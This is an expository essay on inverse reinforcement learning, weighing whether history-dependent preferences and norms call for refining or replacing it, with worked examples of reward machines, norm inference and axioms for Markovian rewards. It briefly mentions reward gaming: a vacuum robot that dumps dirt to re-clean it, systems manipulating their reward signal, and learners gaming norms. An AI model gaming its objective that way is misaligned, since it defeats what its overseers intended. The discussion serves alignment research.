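# Should inverse reinforcement learning be replaced or refined for learning human preferences?

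## Inverse reinforcement learning and the case for changing it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person, an animal or a program wants from its behaviour. An IRL algorithm takes a record of behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, whose total the behaviour roughly maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. But good reward functions are hard to write. Chess has an obvious one, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but there is no obvious one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, examples that Rawat and Rust (2026) borrow in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics.

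Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. He and Andrew Ng gave it its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The dispute over whether to replace IRL concerns its later and much more ambitious use in teaching machines what people value.

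### Three rooms and a robot

IRL normally starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. For example, a robot might move between a kitchen, a hallway and an office, arranged in a row. The rooms are the states and the actions are moves to a neighbouring room, so the robot has a choice only in the hallway, where it can go to the kitchen or the office. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. In this example, the robot earns a reward of 1 each time it enters the office, and a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much.

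This little world is easy to analyse for two reasons. The next room depends only on the current room and the move, which is the Markov property. The reward is also Markovian, since it depends only on the current room, the move and the next room. As Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) explain in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, when both hold, the best move depends only on where the robot is now, so a policy with no memory can do as well as any other.

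The value of an action, written Q, is the total discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. If the robot turns right, it earns 1 and is back in the hallway two moves later, so the hallway's value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.81V, which gives V ≈ 5.26. If it turns left, it earns nothing and is also back two moves later, so turning left has a value of 0.81 × 5.26, or about 4.26.

Now turn the problem round. An observer sees the robot (the demonstrator, in the field's language) turn right, and does not know the reward. To get from the turn to the reward, the observer needs a behaviour model, an assumption that links what a demonstrator wants to what it does. The usual one treats the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational: better actions are likelier, but mistakes happen. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, write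 it as

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′, R)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s, and α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At α = 0 it chooses at random. As α grows it approaches perfect choice.

Suppose the observer considers just two hypotheses, a reward for entering the office and an equal reward for entering the kitchen, and thinks them equally likely. With α = 2, a right turn has probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, under the office hypothesis and 0.12 under the kitchen hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the office hypothesis is now 88% likely, and a second right turn from the hallway raises that to 98%. With α = 0.2, the first turn would have raised it only to 55%. With α = 50, the value Topper and colleagues used in their experiments, the first turn would have made the office hypothesis almost certain. The conclusion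 therefore depends on the assumed α as well as on the robot's behaviour. Even with α given, many other rewards would fit the same turns equally well.

Machine learning researchers usually treat the randomness in this formula as the demonstrator's mistakes. Economists use the same formula, but in the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose optimally, and their choices look random because the analyst has only some of the information they have.

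A simpler way to learn from the robot is to copy it. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a program to make the same choices as the demonstrator, without modelling the reasons for them. Daniel Kasenberg, then a doctoral student at Tufts University, gives two reasons for preferring IRL in a blog post, *AI Ethics* (2017). The learner will meet situations that nobody demonstrated, and it may not be able to make the same movements, for instance if the demonstrator has legs and the learner has wheels. In both cases, the learner can still use a reward to choose its actions, even though it has no demonstrated move it can copy.

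### Four meanings of "history-dependent"

The robot now earns 1 each time it brings coffee from the kitchen to the office, so from the hallway it alternates between turning left and turning right. An observer who records only which rooms it visits will struggle to infer this reward. Each pair of turns has probability 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, under both the office and kitchen hypotheses, so the odds between them stay even however long the observer watches. The hypothesis that the robot has no reward gives each turn probability 0.5 and each pair 0.25. After ten pairs, that hypothesis is nearly six thousand times as likely as either of the others, even though the robot is pursuing a reward. Topper and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result, in which memoryless IRL often returned no reward at all when applied to rewards that depend on the past.

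This is easy to fix by recording in the state whether the robot is carrying coffee, which splits the hallway into two states with a clear best action in each. Adding a record of past events to the state is called state augmentation. It also shows that a preference is history-dependent only relative to a description of the present, when which actions are preferred depends on earlier events that the description leaves out. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to a chosen "state system" and allows the same plan to have different values after a traumatic past and after an elating one.

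People in this dispute use "history" for at least four different things, and an argument about one of them often fails for another.

A triggered rule is one that a past event switches on or off. In Kasenberg's example, whether a tenant must pay rent today depends on whether the tenant has already paid this month. Promises work the same way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that Markovian rewards cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise unless someone engineers the state carefully.

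An ordered task, such as the coffee errand, gives a reward only when its steps are done in the right sequence. The standard tool for such tasks is the reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events, stores what is relevant about them and issues rewards accordingly. For the coffee robot it needs two nodes, "no coffee" and "coffee". Entering the kitchen moves the machine to "coffee", and entering the office from that node gives a reward of 1 and moves it back. Pairing every room with every node gives an ordinary MDP with six states and a Markovian reward. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) observe in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that writing such a machine by hand can be daunting, and they study which recorded trajectories suffice to learn one without seeing any rewards.

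Triggered rules and ordered tasks overlap. In one grid world that Topper and colleagues use, a robot heads for a charging station, but if it gets wet on the way, it should dry off at a towel first.

When goals switch, experience changes which goal the agent pursues. A thirsty mouse looks for water, drinks, and then heads home or explores. An ordinary Markovian reward may describe its behavior well at any one moment, but the switch between goals depends on its history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) gives a clear artificial example. Its simulated demonstrator heads for a goal but keeps a hidden count of the barriers it meets, and each barrier adds 15 percentage points to the chance that it gives up, to a maximum of 90%. Someone who sees only the demonstrator's position cannot tell how likely it is to give up.

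In the last case, the demonstrator is still learning. The reward may be fixed and Markovian, with only the behaviour depending on the past. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before finding out that they like thrillers best. Using a memory-based reward here would be a mistake, because it would represent the viewer as preferring variety at first and thrillers later, when they had preferred thrillers all along and were slow to discover it.

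How much an observer can learn from such a viewer depends on how the viewer learns. If the viewer has "no regret", meaning that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can learn which film type is best but is not guaranteed in general to learn how much better it is. If the viewer is Boltzmann-rational and their own estimates converge on the truth, the observer can learn that too, because how often the viewer makes each mistake indicates how much worse that choice is.

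### The proposal, and the reply from Tufts

The proposal to teach machines human values by IRL takes up very little of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the text that the critics attacked. Its research agenda accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. One heading in the agenda is validity, which means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also do things nobody wanted. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Nobody can prove that a specification is free of this kind of fault, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

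They doubt that anyone could write the specification at all for a machine that acts across many domains. Their example is a utility function that covers an entire body of law. They write that even a literal rendering of the law is far beyond reach and would serve badly, because legislators assume that people with ordinary background values will apply the law flexibly. Training by reward has another flaw, since a capable system may learn to manipulate its reward signal. So they suggest that machines acquire values while running, and say tentatively that IRL "may offer a viable approach". They also allow for other assumptions about how the observed person thinks and for methods modelled on how humans learn ethics, which leaves room for most of the later repairs to IRL.

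Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that IRL by itself is not enough. The technical part of their case is a three-state example whose required behaviour no Markovian reward can reproduce. In the larger, non-mathematical part, they start from robots that share space with people and ask what people need from an agent before they will call its conduct ethical. They identify four elements, which they illustrate with somebody opening a fire hydrant.

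Bystanders want to know what the person at the valve intends to do, because the action may affect the street, the houses, the children playing nearby and the water table, and the intention helps them decide which effects to hold that person responsible for. Knowing each other's intentions also lets people coordinate, since a shared plan requires some understanding of what the others are doing.

The person may have several reasons for turning the valve, such as to let water out, to put out a fire, to save a house, or to keep people safe. These reasons can all be true at once, but each makes different things useful to discuss. Someone can suggest a better way to save the house if they know that is the aim, but not if they know only that the person "prefers" an open valve.

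On their account, norms are neither strict rules nor quantities to maximise. Some work like taboos, which people follow simply by not breaking them. Others are aspirations that people meet to different degrees. Kindness to children, for example, ranges from helping up a child who has fallen to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. Acts that look opposite can follow the same norm, as when one person calls a nurse for someone in pain and another sits and holds the patient's hand. Norms can also conflict, since opening a hydrant to cool children in a heat wave may break emergency water rules in a drought.

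Finally, praise and blame depend on two counterfactuals: what else the agent could have done, and whether it would have taken the same risk on an ordinary day.

All four affect accountability, the paper's main concern. If someone asks a robot in a queue what it is doing, it might answer that it is doing what it has learned counts as standing in line, that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how a queue works. These answers concern its training, its purpose and the norm, and a record of preferences does not distinguish between them. Arnold and colleagues call IRL a "behaviorist" framework with no built-in set of values or rules that a person could inspect and correct. They argue that when such a system makes a mistake, it has nothing to consult about what went wrong, and the mistake may compound before anyone can retrain it.

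They add two worries about data, the first of which is bad examples. They imagine a shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and getting caught shoplifting costs 100. If those amounts simply add up, stealing beats buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%, and an IRL learner that watches a rational thief learns to steal. They concede that any method that learns morality by watching has this problem, though they think an opaque learner is harder to correct by reasoning with it. The second worry is missing examples. Nobody should have to watch a stabbing to learn that stabbing is wrong, and people have norms partly so that they don't have to try everything.

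I think we need to split the complaint about counterfactuals in two to judge how much of it counts against IRL in particular.

 

Inferred rewards are useful for predicting what people would do in circumstances that have not arisen. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car taxes in Denmark, where rates had barely changed for decades, so past data could not show what a cut would do. Economists inferred drivers' preferences from their choices and used them to simulate the cut. But a reward does not justify choosing one course over another in terms the people affected would accept.

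The charge of opacity also depends on the size of the model. Anyone can read and edit a reward for three rooms, but a neural network with millions of weights is much harder to read or edit. A readable rule also does not guarantee that we have found the demonstrator's true reason. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge in their 2018 paper that the demonstrator may not explicitly hold any such rule. The accountability argument is therefore strongest as a demand that the learner store whatever it learns from people in a form that people can inspect, question and correct.

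### Refine, replace or combine

Kasenberg and his colleagues instead propose norm inference, which learns an explicit rule, usually a logical formula, that explains observed behaviour. They write the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences, with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The tenant's duty might be written G(due → F paid), meaning that whenever rent falls due, the tenant pays then or later. An algorithm then translates the formula into a finite automaton that tracks the relevant history, here whether any rent is still owed, so nobody has to add memory to the state by hand.

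Defenders of IRL answer that the missing fact can be added to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that this assumes what the learner is supposed to find out. A designer who knows which past events matter to a norm practically knows the norm already. If the designer stores the whole past to be safe, the learner never meets the same state twice and so cannot generalise. Even a short window of the past requires many states. Sheng and colleagues point out that remembering two steps in a maze of 127 positions takes 16,129 states.

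The remaining option is a learner that discovers what to remember while it learns the reward. Kasenberg and colleagues granted in 2018 that this could work in principle and suggested using the hidden states of a recurrent neural network as the memory, though they thought the result might be too hard to interpret for ethical use. Researchers refining IRL have since built such learners. Topper and colleagues search for the reward machine that best explains the behaviour. Sheng and colleagues train a small recurrent network to decide which of several rewards is in force at each step. The objection that IRL cannot determine what to remember was valid for the standard version of 2000, but it is much weaker against these newer learners.

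Other researchers refine inverse reinforcement learning by changing its model of human behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports experiments in which people watched an agent's choices and judged what it liked. Participants inferred its underlying preferences from how it seemed to plan, rather than simply assuming that it preferred the donut shop because it went there more often. An algorithm that treats choices as near-optimal would miss this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise Boltzmann-rationality on the same grounds, because it treats errors as noise when many human errors are systematic. They favour models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention.

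But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also go further than most refiners would. They hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so even an accurate ranking of outcomes leaves out what someone would need to extend it to new cases. They want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people concerned have agreed on. They also acknowledge a drawback of richer objectives. A utility function over whole histories can express a promise, but if its shape is unrestricted, it can also assign 1 to exactly what the person did and 0 to everything else, which explains the behaviour perfectly without predicting anything.

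The hybrid position keeps reward learning but gives explicit norms priority over the learned reward. Arnold and colleagues recommended this in 2017. In their demonstration, a program learns to cross a three-by-three grid with two goals, the closer of which is forbidden. A logical rule excludes the forbidden goal, and the program maximises its reward among the remaining routes. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, extended the idea to conflicting norms. They expressed the norms as linear temporal logic rules within a Markov decision process and tested the approach on a simulated vacuum cleaner.

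Recent work still takes this approach. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses a symbolic reasoner to weigh the arguments of several stakeholders and supervise a reinforcement learner. The aim is to combine the transparency of explicit rules with the adaptability of trial and error. Alcaraz acknowledges that designers often have to write the norms by hand and that a learner may find ways to game them.

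### A test for what counts as IRL

Some of this disagreement is about labels, and defining "refine" and "replace" resolves most of it. IRL has three parts, which in the standard version are an objective (a Markovian reward), a behaviour model (a Boltzmann-rational or near-optimal demonstrator) and data (a record of actions in known states). A method refines IRL if it changes one of these parts but still explains behaviour as the pursuit of a hidden objective, and replaces IRL if it drops that explanation.

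Reward machines change the form of the objective, as does the switching model of Sheng and colleagues, which has several rewards where standard IRL has one. Both count as refinements. Abdel Sadek and colleagues change the behaviour model. A method that asks people for preference comparisons, which are judgements that one outcome or piece of behaviour is better than another, changes the data. Behavioural cloning is a replacement because it has no objective.

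Norm inference is hard to classify as a replacement or a refinement, but its inventors describe it in terms that suggest refinement. Kasenberg and colleagues define the task as finding a formula such that the recorded behaviour resembles that of an agent trying to satisfy it. They write that to assume such a norm is "to ascribe to that demonstrator an objective", and they liken this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On this reading, the critics have replaced the numerical reward with a formula but still infer an objective from behaviour.

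The test depends on how a method scores its candidates, so a method does not pass merely because its output can be described as the pursuit of something, as any regularity can. Norm inference compares how badly the observed behaviour violates a candidate formula with how badly an agent acting at random would violate it. A formula scores well when the observed behaviour violates it less than random behaviour would, which is the reasoning of IRL in another notation. A program that counted which actions tend to follow which, and called the most common pattern a norm, would fail the test even if it produced the same formula.

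The test applies to each component of a hybrid method separately. In the grid with the forbidden goal, the programmer wrote the prohibition rather than having the program infer it from behaviour, so that component replaces IRL with instruction. If the program had inferred the prohibition by watching others avoid the nearer goal and explaining their detours as attempts to comply, that component would refine IRL.

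## Proofs about preferences that depend on the past

The main technical argument against Markovian rewards is a three-state example from Arnold and colleagues. Their conclusion holds, although one number in the argument is wrong, but the example no longer works as a counterexample once a single bit of memory is added. Later theorems specify exactly what a Markovian reward assumes about preferences. A learner with memory can capture some, but not all, of the preferences that a Markovian reward excludes.

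### A robot that has to alternate

The three states, s0, s1 and s2, are in a row. Proposition p holds only in s0, q only in s1, and r and s only in s2. At either end the robot has one action, a0, which takes it to the middle. In the middle it can choose a1, which leads to s2, or a2, which leads to s0. The first norm requires that whenever p holds, q holds at the next step and r at the step after that. The second requires that whenever s holds, q holds at the next step and r does not hold at the step after that.

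A robot that starts in s0 therefore has to move to s1 (a0) and then to s2 (a1). Now s holds, so it must return to s1 (a0) and then avoid r, which leaves only s0 (a2). The cycle a0, a1, a0, a2 repeats forever. This is the coffee robot's route between kitchen, hallway and office, and it poses the same difficulty, because the right action in the middle state, s1, depends on where the robot has just been.

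Arnold and colleagues rely on the textbook theorem that a Markovian reward always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state. In this world, the value of a1 in s1 is the reward for the move plus the discounted value of carrying on from s2, and neither depends on how the robot got to s1. So Q(s1, a1) and Q(s1, a2) do not change from one visit to the next. If they differ, the action with the higher value is best every time. The robot can alternate without loss only if they are equal, as they are when every reward is zero, and then any other pattern of choices in s1 is just as good. A Markovian reward can therefore permit the required behaviour but cannot make it the only optimal behaviour.

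The paper adds that any memoryless policy, fixed or random, will break the norms "50 percent of the time" in s1. In fact 50% is the best that such a policy can do. Suppose the robot chooses a1 with probability x. Since a1 sends it to s2 and a2 sends it to s0, the norms always require the opposite of its previous choice. In the long run it errs whenever it makes the same choice twice running, which has probability

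x² + (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x(1 − x).

At x = 0.5 this is 0.5, and at x = 0.9 it is 0.82. A robot that always chooses a1 is right only on its first visit, and one that always chooses a2 is never right. The 50% figure probably comes from comparing a fixed choice with the required sequence, in which a1 is correct on every other visit. But a robot acting on its own leaves that sequence as soon as it makes a mistake, because the mistake changes which end it comes from next. The correction strengthens the critics' case, since the fixed policies in their theorem do much worse than they claimed.

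### One bit of memory

The example needs only one extra fact in the state, namely which end the robot came from. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general construction for adding facts about the past to the state. A reward machine has a finite set of nodes U, a starting node u0, possibly some terminal nodes F, and two functions. The function δu takes the current node and the events that have just happened and gives the next node, while δr gives the reward function that applies at each node. A labelling function L lists the events that occur when the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′.

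As with the coffee robot, pairing every state with every node gives an ordinary MDP, called the product. From the pair (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′), where u′ = δu(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the agent receives the reward that δr(u) assigns to the move.

Two nodes are enough for the three-state world, A ("go to s2 next") and B ("go to s0 next"). The machine starts at A. When the robot enters s2 while the machine is at A, it gets a reward of 1 and the machine moves to B. When the robot enters s0 while the machine is at B, it gets a reward of 1 and the machine moves back to A. Every other move gives no reward and leaves the machine at the same node. Three states and two nodes make six pairs, and the robot can reach four of them.

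| Pair | Action | Next pair | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s0, A) | a0 | (s1, A) | 0 |
| (s1, A) | a1 | (s2, B) | 1 |
| (s1, A) | a2 | (s0, A) | 0 |
| (s2, B) | a0 | (s1, B) | 0 |
| (s1, B) | a1 | (s2, B) | 0 |
| (s1, B) | a2 | (s0, A) | 1 |

With a discount of 0.9 per step, obeying the norms in the middle is worth about 5.26 and disobeying once is worth about 4.26 at either node, the same values as in the hallway of the three-room example. So the required sequence is now the only optimal behaviour, and a policy that depends only on the current pair produces it.

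Norm inference pairs the MDP with a formula's automaton in the same way. Kasenberg and colleagues note that the policy with the lowest violation cost is memoryless on the resulting product. That cost is itself a discounted sum over the time steps that one would have to remove for the rest to satisfy the norm. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses automata to turn temporal specifications into rewards. It proves that an optimal memoryless policy on the product is also optimal for the original history-dependent objective, and that the number of automaton states grows only linearly with the length of the formula. When formulas and rewards can both use an automaton, the three-state world gives no reason to prefer a formula to a reward based on what each can express.

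Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine, which has finitely many states, can tell histories apart only by regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. It cannot keep an unlimited count, for instance of how often the agent has visited a state. A duty to return every favour one has received would need such a count, unless someone caps the number of favours outstanding. Linear temporal logic has the same limit, because its formulas also translate into finite automata. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a stronger machine, with a stack for memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that standard machines also cannot represent noisy rewards, because they give fixed numbers, and generalises them to do so.

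### Who decides what to remember

Arnold and colleagues anticipated the repair and described two forms of it. "Moral grouping" starts from complete histories and merges those that are morally alike. "Moral splitting" starts from ordinary states and separates those that look identical but have different morally relevant pasts. They object that either process would come from outside IRL.

The two routes can lead to the same result. According to a lemma in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026), any finite memory sorts histories into groups, and two histories in the same group still share a group after the same events are added to both. In the three-state world, a robot that has made 20 choices in the middle could have any of 1,048,576 histories, but applying the norms to its next choice requires only two groups. A learner that uses only those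 two groups encounters each of them repeatedly.

Kasenberg and colleagues' claim that choosing the right memory is as good as knowing the norm is too strong for the three-state world. A designer who adds "the previous state" to the state description still leaves four fixed policies open in the middle state: always go to s2, always go to s0, carry on to the far end, or turn back. IRL has to use the demonstrations to decide between them. The designer needs to know how much of the past the norm depends on, which is much less than knowing what the norm requires.

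But the designer often will not know even that. In Kasenberg and colleagues' next example, a care robot must remember whether its patient last gave or withdrew consent. The last signal may be arbitrarily old, so no fixed window of recent steps is always long enough.

In such cases the learner has to find the memory along with the reward, just as norm inference finds it along with the formula. Shehab and colleagues look for pairs of histories on which the remaining candidate machines split evenly, so that one answer can eliminate half of them. This takes considerable computation because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

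Both approaches need a vocabulary of events, and someone has to tell the robot when p, q, r and s are true. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients* lists an interface that labels events as the main requirement of reward machines. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their own propositions must be supplied too, but reply that IRL algorithms also tend to need hand-picked features. Shehab and colleagues try to recover the labels along with the machine. The objection about foresight therefore applies to both approaches, and it concerns which events a learner can recognise at least as much as whether it learns rewards or rules.

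### What a Markovian reward assumes

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines in general which tasks a Markovian reward can express. In its setup, Alice has a task in mind, and Bob maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind of task, the paper proves that some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

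One example has two states and two actions. Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state, but she does not mind which action he chooses in which state. A Markov reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state. Bob can then choose the same action in both states and still be optimal, which Alice wanted to rule out. A Markov reward function also cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if any of the four directions is acceptable.

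This differs from the three-state world because every policy that Alice accepts is memoryless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markovian reward can make any single memoryless policy optimal if the policy fixes one action per state. The problem is that Alice accepts two policies but rejects mixtures of them. Memory still solves this, because if the state records what Bob last did in the other state, she can reward him for doing something different.

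Abel and colleagues also give a fast test for whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the discounted frequency with which the policy takes that action in that state. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving many such inequalities at once, either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. The researchers tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markovian reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks reveal little about human norms, though, so we can't infer from these proportions how often the problem would arise in practice.

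The original theorem shows only that some finite environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward expresses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as applying to every finite environment, which is too strong. A world with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because Alice can reward the acceptable actions equally and the others not at all.

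In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a reward. They start from preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, rather than between policies. They ask what must be true of these preferences for a Markovian reward to exist.

Their first four conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

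- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these guarantee a utility u(h) for every history h, and this utility gives a kind of reward. The reward for a further move t after h is u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t means h followed by t. But this reward may depend on the whole history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

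A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward Markovian. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any move t and any two continuations A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. A shared first step may shrink the difference between two futures or even erase it, but it may never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when a Markovian reward represents the preferences, with a discount that may vary from move to move. They have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

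The axiom shows what went wrong in the three-state world. Let A be choosing a1 in the middle state and B be choosing a2 there. The norms favour A after s0, so u(A) must be greater than u(B), but they favour B after s2, so u(B) must also be greater than u(A). The extra bit removes this contradiction because choosing a1 after s0 and choosing it after s2 become moves in different states. Bowling and colleagues find that Alice's two-state task breaks the same axiom. They also suggest that a version of the axiom for states paired with a finite machine would cover every preference that such a machine can express.

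Bowling and colleagues treat another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples differently. Alice wants Bob to prefer one of two policies that differ only in what he does in a state he never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so on Bowling and colleagues' account she has no basis for preferring either. This seems right if preferences are about what happens. Someone who cares about Bob's character might disagree, since a person who would steal given the chance has the same record as an honest person until that chance arises.

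### Risk, fairness and limits

Adding memory can fix violations of the fifth axiom, but not of the other four. Skalse and Abate help distinguish the two cases with results on three families of tasks. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. In a complex environment a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

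How cautious people are about risk can depend partly on what they have already received. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. The certain 5 then scores √5, or about 2.24, while the gamble scores half of √11, or about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their totals differ only by a scale factor and a constant, provided the discount is at least 0.5. A Markovian reward therefore can't reproduce the ranking that results from applying the square root, or another standard concave function, to the total.

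Adding the running total to the state removes this obstacle. If the total so far is c, a reward of √(c + x) − √c for gaining x adds up, over an episode without discounting, to the square root of the final total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows how much this helps dynamic programming, the standard method of computing optimal policies step by step. In undiscounted tasks of fixed length, dynamic programming with ordinary states can optimise only the expected total or the expected value of an exponential of it. With the running total in the state, it can optimise expected utilities of the total in general.

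A penalty on variance is harder to handle. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and then picks 0 or 1 to add to it. The objective is the average total minus four times its variance. Always picking 1 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, while picking the opposite of the first number makes the total exactly 1 every time, which scores 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state overcomes it. A larger state does recover the best behaviour, because the agent can remember the first number and earn a reward for picking the opposite, but it does not recover the objective, which also violates independence. A certain 1 scores 1 and a certain 0 scores 0. If each is replaced with a gamble that gives 0 half the time and the original amount otherwise, the first scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and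 the second still scores 0. The ranking reverses, and no fact about the agent's past explains why.

Markovian rewards also cannot express some tasks with several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can replace several rewards only if the task amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of them. Strict priorities among the rewards do not meet this condition, except in trivial cases, and neither does maximizing the lowest of several expected totals.

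A parent has one treat and two children. If the parent judges by the smaller of the children's expected shares, tossing a coin is better than giving the treat to either child outright. But the expected reward of a toss is the average of the rewards for its two results, so it cannot exceed both unless the parent values the toss itself. Memory does help if there is a treat every day and the parent cares about what each child actually gets. The parent then only needs to remember who had the last treat and alternate.

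Limits on risk give the clearest example of why memory cannot fix a violation of independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while keeping the chance of breaking something to at most 10%. Driving fast means 10 deliveries and a 15% chance of breakage. Driving carefully means 6 deliveries and a 5% chance, so the robot should drive carefully. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the robot works at all that day. Planning to drive fast gives 5 expected deliveries and a 7.5% risk, while planning to drive carefully gives 3 and 2.5%, so the robot should now plan to drive fast. If the coin sends it to work, it takes a 15% risk that the rule would have forbidden without the coin. Bowling and colleagues consider this pattern hard to defend, because what the agent should do after one history depends on another history that never happened. An engineer might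 reply that a risk budget for a whole fleet works this way.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) treats the two problems separately. Its method adds three quantities to the state: one records the relevant history, one turns the limit on probability into a sum over time, and one tracks the discount. The problem is then Markovian, but the limit remains. The method handles this limit with a Lagrange dual, which in effect adds a penalty for breaking it. An IRL learner that observed the resulting behavior could mistake this penalty for a fixed dislike of risk, and would then apply it in settings where the same limit implies a different penalty.

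Completeness may also fail. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values such as justice and mercy, which people may be unable to rank against each other. This is different from finding them equally good, and a longer memory does not make people able to rank them.

### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate's last family of tasks, which they call "modal", is new to reinforcement learning. Modal tasks concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

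They prove that, for any one environment, an ordinary Markovian reward can express such a task. Someone can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. But no single Markovian reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the modal part makes no real difference. Suppose a learner watches a robot avoid a cellar because the door locks behind anyone who enters. If the learner infers a penalty for cellars, it will avoid a harmless cellar in the next building and walk out onto a balcony with the same kind of lock.

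The relevant fact is where the doors lead, so remembering more of the past would not prevent this mistake. The learner needs a reward that takes a model of the environment as one of its inputs, which is how Skalse and Abate define modal rewards. Replacing the reward with a norm in linear temporal logic would not help either because, as they point out, that logic can describe only what actually happens. Computation tree logic, a related logic that can refer to several possible futures, can express many statements about what could happen. Arnold and colleagues were right that people judge an agent partly by what else it could have done, but the logic their group chose for norm inference cannot express those alternatives, and neither can the rewards it was meant to replace.

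## Proofs about what behaviour reveals

A reward with memory can express most of the preferences in the critics' examples, but an observer can never fully determine a demonstrator's reward from behaviour alone. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, but some would ruin any attempt to act on the inferred reward. Learning rules instead of rewards does not remove this ambiguity.

### One robot, many rewards

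When α = 2, the robot that earns 1 for entering the office, with no coffee involved, turns right from the hallway 88% of the time. Many other rewards would produce exactly the same behaviour.

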